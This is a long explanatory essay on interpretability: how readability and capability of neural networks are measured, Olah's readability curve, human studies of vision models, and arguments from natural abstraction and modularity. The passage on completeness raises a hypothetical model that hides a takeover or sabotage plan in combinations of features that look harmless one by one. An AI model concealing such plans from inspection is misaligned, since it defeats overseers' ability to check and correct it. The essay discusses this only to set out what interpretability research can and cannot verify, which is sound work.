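# Whether highly capable neural networks can have internal representations that people can read

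## What the question asks, and how readability and capability are measured

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network is a program that repeats simple arithmetic a very large number of times. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in that arithmetic, so nobody has a list of what each number is for. Anyone with the file can inspect all of them, but this explains little about how the network works, much like reading a printout of a compiled program.

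Researchers disagree about how far this obscurity goes. Some think the most capable networks organise their internal representations in ways that people can learn to read. Others expect the representations to have no clear order, or an order too unfamiliar for people to follow. Researchers disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they measure readability and capability in different ways.

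### The parts of a network

Each connection in a neural network has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one part of the network affects the next. A weight of 2 turns an incoming 3 into a contribution of 6. A neuron adds up its contributions and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. With that function, contributions of 6 and −1 give an activation of 5. Neurons at the same stage form a layer. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model used in many interpretability experiments, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each, or 307,200 in all.

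Training usually starts from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent. The procedure calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the network's error, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over a huge number of examples. The error depends only on the network's outputs, so ordinary training doesn't directly reward internal structure that people can read, and any such structure can arise only as a by-product of getting the outputs right.

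Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its own result to it. Attention components carry information from one token to another, and blocks called MLPs contain the neurons. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so doubling the activation doubles what the neuron adds. *Talking Heads* studied two language models and found that they write features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them.

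### Features, circuits and ablation

A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in that space. For example, in a layer of three neurons, plural nouns might push the activations along the direction (1, 0, 1), so that the first and third neurons represent the plural together. If a feature's direction lies along one neuron's axis, a researcher can read the feature from that neuron.

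Chris Olah's June 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, explains why researchers need to find the right units to understand a network. Olah, who did much to found this line of research, compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its activations to the program's memory, and its features to the program's variables. A line of code that adds 5 to x is meaningless to someone who does not know what x stands for. Similarly, researchers can interpret a weight only if they know what the two things it connects represent.

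Olah admits that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. Defining features as properties that people can put into words excludes anything beyond human understanding, so the claim that a network's features are readable becomes trivial. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed. This definition is vaguer, but it leaves open whether people would understand the features.

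A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated ones. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Cammarata, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, essay, October 2026). The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. This explanation led many researchers to stop studying individual neurons and instead extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

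The word "apparently" matters in that definition. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, reinterpreted a neuron that fires for foxes' faces and car fronts as a detector of pointy objects. It also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), notes that the label can depend on what one counts as a single concept and on whether one looks at the neuron's inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John" to the residual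 stream, for John the Ripper in the first and John the evangelist in the second.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a small circuit, for example, a neuron that detects wheels and a neuron that detects windscreens might both feed a neuron that detects cars. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off or replacing a component and seeing what changes in the output. If the car neuron stays just as active without the wheel neuron, either the proposal is wrong or the network has another way to compute the same result.

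### Measuring capability

The basic measure for a language model is pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, where lower is better. The error on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in another, its errors are 0.69 and 2.30, and its loss over the two is 1.50.

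Loss changes smoothly, so it is a convenient measure of how much an ablation harms a model. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, each time the model ran. The loss rose by 2.9 percent. But loss is an average over tokens, so it can obscure large errors on a few of them. If an ablation raised the error by 5 on one token in a thousand and left the others unchanged, the loss would rise by only 0.005, even if those rare tokens were the decisive steps in a calculation.

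Benchmarks test ability more directly than loss does. They are sets of problems with known answers, such as mathematics questions or faulty programs to repair, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. They cover a narrower range of abilities than loss does, and some of the problems may have been in the model's training data. A report that a readable network is "as capable" as an ordinary one could mean that the two have equal loss or equal benchmark scores, and neither guarantees the other.

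### Measuring readability

Readability has no agreed measure. The most direct test is to give people a description of a neuron and see whether they can predict its response to new inputs. This is slow and noisy. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) describes a crowdsourced study with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, a target cost of about $2.20 per neuron-description pair, and an expected error of 20 to 25 percent in the resulting correlation. At that price, checking one description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost roughly $676,000.

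*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the explanation score, which uses language models instead of human raters. GPT-4 first reads passages on which a neuron fires strongly and writes a short description of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4 uses only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

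Take an invented neuron with the description "words for dogs", and six tokens of text:

| | The | old | terrier | and | Ford's | puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted activation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| True activation, dogs only | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| True activation, dogs and makes of car | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Write a for the true activations, p for the predicted ones, and ā and p̄ for their averages. The correlation is

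r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

For the neuron that responds only to dogs, both averages are 2.5. The top line comes to 60.5 and the two sums under the root to 63.5 and 61.5, which gives a correlation of about 0.97. If the neuron also fires at 7 on "Ford's", because it responds to makes of car as well, the top line drops to 43 and the first sum rises to 69.3. This one unexplained firing in six tokens lowers the correlation to about 0.66. A researcher cannot tell from the correlation alone whether a better description exists or whether the neuron has no short one.

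In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. It is tempting to take this as a fact about the network. The score also depends on the models that do the describing and predicting, however. In course notes on the method, Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, point out that scores improved slowly as the explaining model grew and plummeted as the explained model grew. The choice of unit matters too. In the layer that Bills and colleagues used for comparison, neurons averaged 0.147 on a mixture of strongly activating and random text, while directions that the researchers had searched for averaged 0.718. (The search optimised those directions for this same score, so some of the gap is no surprise.)

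A description can score high and still be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the score comes from five passages that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones, so the error can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of catching the error is about 0.5 percent. EleutherAI, an open research group, notes that an overly broad description could lead the predicting model to mark the word "stop" in every context, and the correlation could still be high.

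Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, using sentences chosen to expose both kinds of mistake. On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the strings that matched its description, and only 50 percent of the strings on which it fired matched the description. They also copied a neuron's activation from one sentence into another, for instance within the prompt "The year after Y is", to see whether the model's answer would change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied. Newer models write better descriptions than GPT-4, but the trouble with rare inputs comes from the sampling, so a better explainer does not remove it. Researchers still use the correlation; for example, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used it in *NeuronScope* to judge their descriptions of polysemantic neurons.

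Other measures apply to whole computations. One is the size of the circuit for a task, which is the number of components the model needs to do the task about as well as before. A person can study a circuit of twenty neurons, but probably not one of 200,000. Circuit size can also be given as a share of the model's neurons, and the two measures can rank models differently. inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an unreviewed post of November 2026, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

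The strictest measure is the length of a proof of the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input always establishes how accurate it is, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts. A compact proof is a formal guarantee much shorter than that exhaustive check. Writing one requires understanding enough of the mechanism to handle many inputs at once.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

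Arguments about readable networks tend to run together four claims, which need different evidence:

1. Existence: capable networks contain clean structure, that is, parts with distinct and stable roles.
2. Discovery: people can find that structure and describe it, with whatever tools they manage to build.
3. Completeness: people can find enough of it to rule a behaviour out, for example to establish that a model will not sabotage a program on any input.
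4. Cost: developers can build readability into a network while giving up little capability.

People can find clean structure in a network only if it exists, but it could exist without anyone being able to describe it. OpenAI listed this as a limit of its method, since some neurons might represent single concepts that humans do not understand or have no words for. The claim about cost is somewhat separate, because developers might learn to train readable networks cheaply even if ordinary ones turned out to be too tangled to read.

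Completeness is by far the most demanding, because it concerns every input, including those no researcher has thought to try. Even a high average over sampled text cannot establish it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a deliberately absurd example, reported by the Hindustan Times. A neuron that really does detect pointed objects could still be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with a representation of socks. Both parts are clean and both descriptions are true, so existence holds, but someone who had read each part separately would have no grounds for ruling out the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons and far more triples, and many of these combinations may never appear in test data.

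Olah's essay contains the start of a reply. A programmer who reverse-engineers a program does not try every input, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. Similarly, a combination of pointed objects and socks can affect the output only if some later component responds to it, and an analyst can inspect that component's weights. The analyst could therefore look for components that respond to the combination instead of testing pairs one by one. This seems right in principle, but the analyst would still have to account for every later component that might respond, and recognise a dangerous one even when its individual inputs look harmless.

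## 2001–2023: From an assumed trade-off to the idea that stronger models are clearer

Long before anyone looked inside a large language model, researchers were arguing about how much accuracy a readable model gives up, and most of them assumed that a more accurate model had to be harder to read. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided his field into two cultures. One assumes that a random process of a known form produced the data and estimates its parameters, for instance by fitting a straight line to incomes and years of schooling. The other treats the process as unknown and accepts any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too much on the first approach, and he recommended the second as more accurate.

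Cynthia Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, revisits two of Breiman's arguments. The first is that many different models fit the same data about equally well, so a statistician can't tell which of them generated the data. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The second, his "Occam dilemma", is that an algorithmic model has to be complex to be accurate, so there is a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

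The assumption became close to official in 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. Its announcement included a chart that plotted more accurate machine learning methods as less explainable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reprinted the chart and called it fictional. Its axes have no units, and it isn't based on an experiment. She also doubted that anyone could produce such a curve fairly, since it might mean comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

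### Simple models on structured data

Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least as a general rule. Her main evidence comes from structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of arrests. She reports that deep networks and other complex classifiers often do no better on such data than a short list of rules or a weighted sum, if the data is well prepared.

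One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a one-sentence alternative, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. COMPAS isn't a neural network, which weakens this comparison as evidence about them. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it.

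CORELS finds its rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS solved the Florida case in under a minute. Part of the difficulty of making a readable model here is the computing and expert time it takes.

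A readable model can also expose mistakes that a test of accuracy would miss. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted the risk of death for 14,199 pneumonia patients with a model of the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g is a fixed function that rescales it, and each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or blood pressure. Each fᵢ is a curve that a doctor can look at on its own, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of facts. The researchers noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals knew this and treated asthmatic patients so aggressively that they survived more often than others. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit first, so this prediction would have been disastrous in use, even though it matched the records. Testing the model on more records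 from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those records would have contained the same pattern.

Rudin had a similar experience when predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and trying again. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that the two approaches performed equally well on that data.

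She explains such cases by turning Breiman's Rashomon effect against his Occam dilemma. Take the lowest error that any known method achieves on a dataset, add a small tolerance ε, and call every model within that limit the Rashomon set:

{ f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

If the best method is wrong 30 percent of the time and ε is one point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 31 percent of the time. We can't distinguish finely between models with a finite dataset, so the set may be large. If its members also differ a lot, it probably contains some that a simple function can approximate. In her 2025 paper, Rudin calls this effect a key tool in proving that the dilemma disappears, though she grants that Breiman didn't have the computers that make this easy to see.

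The argument is only probabilistic, and it is weaker for data that doesn't come in tables. A column headed "age" has a meaning before any model is trained, but a single pixel means almost nothing, so a rule list about a few pixels would be useless. A network that classifies photographs has to construct its own features, and people then have to work out what they are. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in vision and that readability is much harder to define there.

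Her group's answer was a network with an extra final layer that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head resembles one stored head and the throat resembles one stored throat, using a weighted sum of those similarities. (Concept bottleneck models, which first predict properties that people have named and then answer from those, have a similar aim.) Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from, but on a standard collection of bird photographs, one of them reached 80 percent when the best model of the time reached 89. The layers that determine what counts as a similar head are still those of an ordinary network, so people can inspect only the last step.

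Deep networks do have large Rashomon sets. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of image, language and medical models that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies had nearly identical test scores but performed very differently on extra tests, such as tests of how well they coped with irrelevant changes to the input. So developers can often improve a second property without losing accuracy. But thousands of equally accurate networks could all be unreadable, and nobody has found a rule list or a sum of curves that predicts arbitrary text nearly as well as a transformer.

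### The claims of "Zoom In"

Chris Olah's team at OpenAI examined an ordinary image network one neuron at a time, rather than looking for a simpler substitute. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims based on this work. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They presented these claims as speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

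Their evidence comes mostly from InceptionV1, a Google image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The most carefully studied case is a group of neurons that detect curves at particular angles. Photographs that strongly activate one of these neurons contain curves at the expected angle. If a researcher gradually rotates such a photograph, the neuron stops firing and the detector for the next angle starts.

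The weights show how the network does this. Each of these neurons receives input from simpler curve detectors at a five-by-five grid of positions. Along the path of the curve, the weights from simple detectors with a similar angle are positive, and those from detectors with the opposite angle are negative. The neuron therefore fires when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. The researchers then set all the weights by hand to follow this mechanism, and their version behaved much like the original. This is stronger evidence than a good description score, because a neuron built from a wrong account of the mechanism would probably have behaved differently.

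One less obvious family of neurons responds to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. This puzzled the team until they realised that it helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. In later layers, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them into neurons that respond to either.

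The claims go well beyond this evidence. Olah and colleagues wrote that thousands of hours of study convinced them that the typical neuron is understandable, but they gave no count of the neurons they understood. Their only evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was that curve detectors and detectors of fine and smooth texture appeared in four vision networks. Both are simple features from early layers, where similarity between networks is least surprising. Olah and colleagues also regarded polysemantic neurons, such as the one for cat faces and car fronts, as a major obstacle. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

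### Olah's curve

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts as evhub, described a curve Olah liked to draw that plots a model's readability against its strength. On this curve, very simple models are easy to read. Readability then falls, because a middling model lacks the capacity to represent the concepts it needs and uses confused ones instead. Stronger models can represent the real concepts, so readability rises again until roughly human level. Beyond that it falls a second time, as the model's concepts stay crisp but become alien to people. The first dip became known as the valley of confused abstractions.

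Olah later gave the examples he had in mind. The simplest is a linear model that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. It has one weight per pixel for each digit, so anyone can print the weights for "3" as a picture and see which pixels count for or against it. Adding a single hidden layer makes the model very hard to understand, because each pixel now affects the answer through many neurons, which need not correspond to anything like a pen stroke. Larger convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all over an image, are perhaps slightly easier to understand. AlexNet, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection of photographs, has quite a few neurons that people can interpret, and InceptionV1 seemed even clearer to him.

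He also warned people not to take the curve too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and his observations were neither rigorous nor systematic. He originally attributed the pattern to confused concepts in weak models, but he also listed other possible explanations and suspected a mixture. Networks trained on small datasets may memorise accidental details, which are hard to interpret. Larger networks may have less superposition because they have more neurons available. Memorised details may also encourage superposition, since each is so rarely active that it can share neurons with little interference. Or the pattern may be peculiar to vision models, or to the ones he studied.

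If weak models are confused because they lack capacity, a bigger network trained on the same photographs should be clearer. If they are confused because they memorise, developers need more varied data, and a bigger network might even be less clear. Olah's examples can't show which explanation is right, because the dataset changes from digits to photographs at the same time as the network changes.

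The far end of the curve is even more speculative. When asked where he would place AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go far better than any person, Olah guessed that it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with enough effort. On this view, people can learn "alien" concepts, but doing so takes more and more work. Hubinger suspected that the final decline depends on people reading the networks unaided, and that it might disappear if AI systems helped.

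Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, wasn't persuaded. Go programs had changed how people play, but he knew of no new knowledge of the game gained by looking inside one. He also thought that clear concepts might be hard to find. People have concepts that other people grasp at once, yet neuroscientists can't recover most of them from the wiring of a brain. Olah had already answered a broader version of this doubt by citing earlier pessimism about vision models, which he wrote that many people in 2013 thought were impossible to really understand.

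### Whether the curve fits language models

Neel Nanda objected that the curve looks wrong for language models. One-layer transformers, the smallest kind, are easier to read than large ones, but the curve suggests that small language models should be in the valley and large ones should be leaving it. A defender can reply that a one-layer transformer is a simple model, like the linear digit classifier, and that the largest language models of the time had not yet got past the valley. This reply keeps the curve consistent with the evidence but makes it very hard to refute, because a defender can call any readable small model simple and any unreadable large model not yet strong enough.

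Another proposed repair is to change what the vertical axis measures. Suppose researchers understand all ten of the things a tiny model can do, and 200 of the 1,000 things a large one can do. They understand twenty times as many abilities in the large model, but only 20 percent of the total rather than 100 percent. The curve might therefore hold for the number of abilities understood but not for the share. That would be useful to someone who wants to learn from a network, but much less reassuring to someone who has to rule out a dangerous behaviour, because 800 abilities would remain unexplained.

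Olah thinks language differs from vision. Features in language models are typically active much more rarely than those in vision models, so they interfere with each other less when in superposition. He expects superposition to be the main reason language models are hard to read.

### Testing the curve on people

An early measurement seemed to support the rising part of the curve. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues compared what activates each unit of a vision network with objects that people had outlined and labelled in photographs. By this measure, the networks from most to least interpretable were ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which is roughly their order of strength. However, the score is the number of units that match a labelled concept, so a network with more units has more chances to score, and a unit that responds to something nobody labelled isn't counted.

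*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) instead used human judgments to compare nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. In some pairs, both networks had the same design, but one was trained on about one million ImageNet photographs and the other on 400 million images from the web. These comparisons made it possible to examine size and data separately, which Olah's examples don't allow.

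The study tested 84 randomly chosen units from each network. A unit here is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, one detector applied across the whole image. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that greatly lower its activation, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Thirty people judged each unit. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks for attention and care.

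Participants were right about 80 percent of the time, and it made little difference which network the unit came from. Units were no easier to read in networks that had more weights, were trained on more images or scored higher on ImageNet, where accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 percent. The two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, though most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant.

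The 80 percent also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extreme ends of each unit's range, and people had mostly learned to recognise those extremes. Performance fell sharply in a harder version, run on two of the networks, which used images from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation. Even an image at the 99th percentile is a strong example, since only about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs activate the unit more.

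The study's comparison starts with GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, which is the clearest network on Olah's list. It therefore tests whether clarity keeps rising after that point on his curve, but doesn't test the earlier rise from one hidden layer to AlexNet and beyond. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of a continued rise over a thirteenfold increase in size. However, this result applies to single units, and they acknowledge that a network might spread its features over several neurons. A stronger network could then have clearer features even if its individual neurons looked no clearer.

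### Later human studies

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the 2023 task. Participants could sometimes pick the right image by elimination, because the nine low-activation images showed them what the unit doesn't respond to. To check this, Colin and colleagues replaced the nine strongest images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Without elimination, participants should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a ViT. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original study, at 83 percent to the ViT's 80, but the ViT's score was about 27 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50's was 23 points above.

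This undermines the suggestion that newer designs are less readable. It weakens the main finding less, because a shift of a few points is below the ten that Zimmermann and colleagues treated as practically important. But Colin and colleagues ran the check on only two of the nine networks, so nobody knows how the full ranking would change.

Their own study dealt with both problems. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features, so that a feature spread over many neurons would still count, and they replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. Some participants saw examples of a feature and then clicked where they expected it to appear in a new photograph, with chance performance scored as 50. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers used a language model to measure how similar people's descriptions were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses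 from 377 people on six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four were "foundation models", trained without such labels for use in many tasks.

| Model | Training | Locating the feature | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71 | 0.433 |
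| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models score lower on readability than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labels, although they have higher ImageNet accuracy. Colin and colleagues suggest that such models may have developed superhuman features that help with the task but are hard for people to follow, which would fit the last part of Olah's curve. But Colin and colleagues deny that there is a trade-off, because readability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three visual tasks.

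That denial seems too strong for six models, because a correlation across so few has to exceed about 0.8 in size to count as significant. For classifying images and for dividing them into labelled regions, every correlation with readability was negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. The correlations were close to zero only on the third task, which tests whether a model can tell which patches belong to the same object. The data are compatible with no relationship and also with a moderate trade-off. They provide even less evidence about scale, because five of the six models are the same size. In the one comparison where mainly size differs, between ViT-S and ViT-B, people located the larger model's features more accurately and agreed more about what they were.

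Participants also rated their confidence in their descriptions. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last both for locating features and for agreement. People can find a network easy to read even when they are misreading it, which is a reason to be careful with informal impressions of clarity, including those behind Olah's curve.

Across the six models, readability rose with how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image. The correlation was 0.91 for locating features and 0.82 for agreement. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable pattern of this kind among individual units, so it may hold only for averages over whole models. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages concentrated features, and people located its features much better than DINOv2's. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that developers could train for readability directly,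 but people located CLIP's features just as well, and its training doesn't explicitly encourage concentration.

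## 2021–2026: Whether learning favours clean and modular structure

The human studies tested how well people can read particular vision networks, but not whether training tends to produce clean structure, so they are a poor guide to networks that nobody has built yet. Since 2021 several researchers have given theoretical reasons to expect clean structure, based on physics, how training works, biology and the growing similarity between separately trained models. Others doubt it, and their most striking evidence is a pair of small networks that produce the same image of a skull but compute it in very different ways.

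### Summaries of what matters at a distance

The most ambitious argument is the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who posts as johnswentworth, set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In most physical systems, only a small part of the information affects anything far away.
2. A learner with limited memory predicts distant things best by keeping that small part and discarding the rest.
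3. People and neural networks are both learners of this kind, and they learn about the same world.
4. **Thus:** they will arrive at approximately the same concepts.

"Far away" can mean distant in space, later in time, or separated by many intermediate steps. Write X for the full state of a system, Y for something far from it, and S(X) for a summary of the system. The summary contains everything relevant if

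P(Y | X) = P(Y | S(X))

Someone who has only the summary can then predict Y as well as someone who knows every detail.

A sealed litre of helium at room temperature contains about 2.4 × 10²² atoms. A full description needs three numbers for each atom's position and three for its velocity, or about 1.4 × 10²³ numbers in all. But an engineer who wants to predict what a pressure gauge on the container will read in a minute needs only two numbers, the total energy E and the volume V. Each atom collides billions of times a second, which soon scrambles the details of its motion, but collisions don't change the total energy, and the container fixes the volume. The pressure is 2E/3V, so 150 joules of energy in 0.001 cubic metres gives 100,000 pascals, about normal atmospheric pressure. Keeping track of energy and volume would therefore help any learner that has to predict such gauge readings.

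Wentworth's "Telephone theorem" explains why so little information survives. *Natural Abstractions*, an outside review of his work, includes a formal proof. If people in a chain pass on a yes or a no, and each gets it wrong 1 percent of the time, the correlation between the first message and the last is 0.98ⁿ after n steps, which is 0.13 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 500. Information that degrades a little at every step eventually disappears, so whatever still matters far away must have passed along almost unchanged, like the energy of the gas.

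The claim about the physical world seems right for many systems, and Wentworth argues that something like it must be true fairly often for science to work. The argument that different learners will share these good summaries is weaker, because what counts as far away depends on what the learner has to predict. Predicting a single atom's next collision requires the details that the engineer threw away. Similarly, training rewards a language model for predicting every token, including those in web page menus and garbled code, and people have few concepts for the regularities in such text.

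A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that people's abstractions also differ between languages, cultures and even academic fields, although human brains are nearly identical, and considered the strong form of the hypothesis pretty much false. A defender could reply that these abstractions divide up the same structure in different ways. For example, two languages may draw the line between blue and green in different places, but their speakers can learn each other's words. This reply supports only the weaker hypothesis that people could learn a network's concepts but might not have them already.

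Nearly two years after Wentworth announced the project, outside reviewers complained that the theory still had no major empirical tests. He answered that he had many pieces of evidence for a rough version, though some were hard to show to others, and that he was still working out the details.

### Parts that have to read one another

Another argument from 2021 is that networks which train well also tend to be interpretable. Gradient descent changes all of a network's circuits at once, so a circuit that uses another's output can keep working only if that output keeps roughly the same meaning while both change. A fragile representation would break at each update. Networks should therefore learn faster if their circuits represent things in robust ways that many other circuits can use. On this view, larger networks may train faster because they represent things this way.

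Defenders of the view that learning favours clean and modular structure cite the finding that when an MLP layer in a transformer pushes the model towards a particular next token, it represents that token with the same vector the model uses for it as an input. A network that only packed information as tightly as possible would not need to use the same vector for both. However, many transformers, including GPT-2, are designed to use a single table of vectors for input and output, which partly explains the match in those models.

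They also compare networks with brains. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that an electric current through certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in people a decade later. None of them could copy a brain, pause it or rerun it on a different input, as researchers routinely do with networks. Brains did not evolve to be readable, yet these researchers found something meaningful in them with crude electrodes. Developers who aim for readable networks should therefore be able to do better.

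One critic replied that brains are a special case because they have to survive blows and parasites, which favours redundancy. Optimisation instead favours compact solutions, and the shortest program for a task would be almost impossible to modify or explain. But the analogy with the shortest program seems to fail, because training works in small steps, which couldn't improve a program that is so hard to modify. Developers also often disrupt their networks on purpose, for instance with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training.

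A more serious objection is that finding a reward centre gives a clue about an animal's state but doesn't show what the animal will do or why. Similarly, the rest of a string theorist's brain can use the theorist's concepts, but most people could learn little about them beyond a few vague associations. One circuit uses another's output through weights that training has fitted to it, so it doesn't need a description in words. A code could be stable and useful to many circuits without matching any human concept. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect clean structure, but much less reason to expect that people can describe it.

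### Modular goals and modular networks

A module is a group of components with strong connections to each other and weak connections to everything else. A modular network would be easier to understand because a researcher could study one part at a time. Organisms are modular, but designs produced by simulated evolution usually aren't, and biologists have tried to explain the difference.

*Evolution of Modularity* describes an experiment by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who evolved logic circuits under various conditions. When they selected circuits for computing one fixed function, the results were highly non-modular. When they changed the function every 20 generations, to another one built from the same sub-problems, modules appeared. One such pair of functions is

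(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

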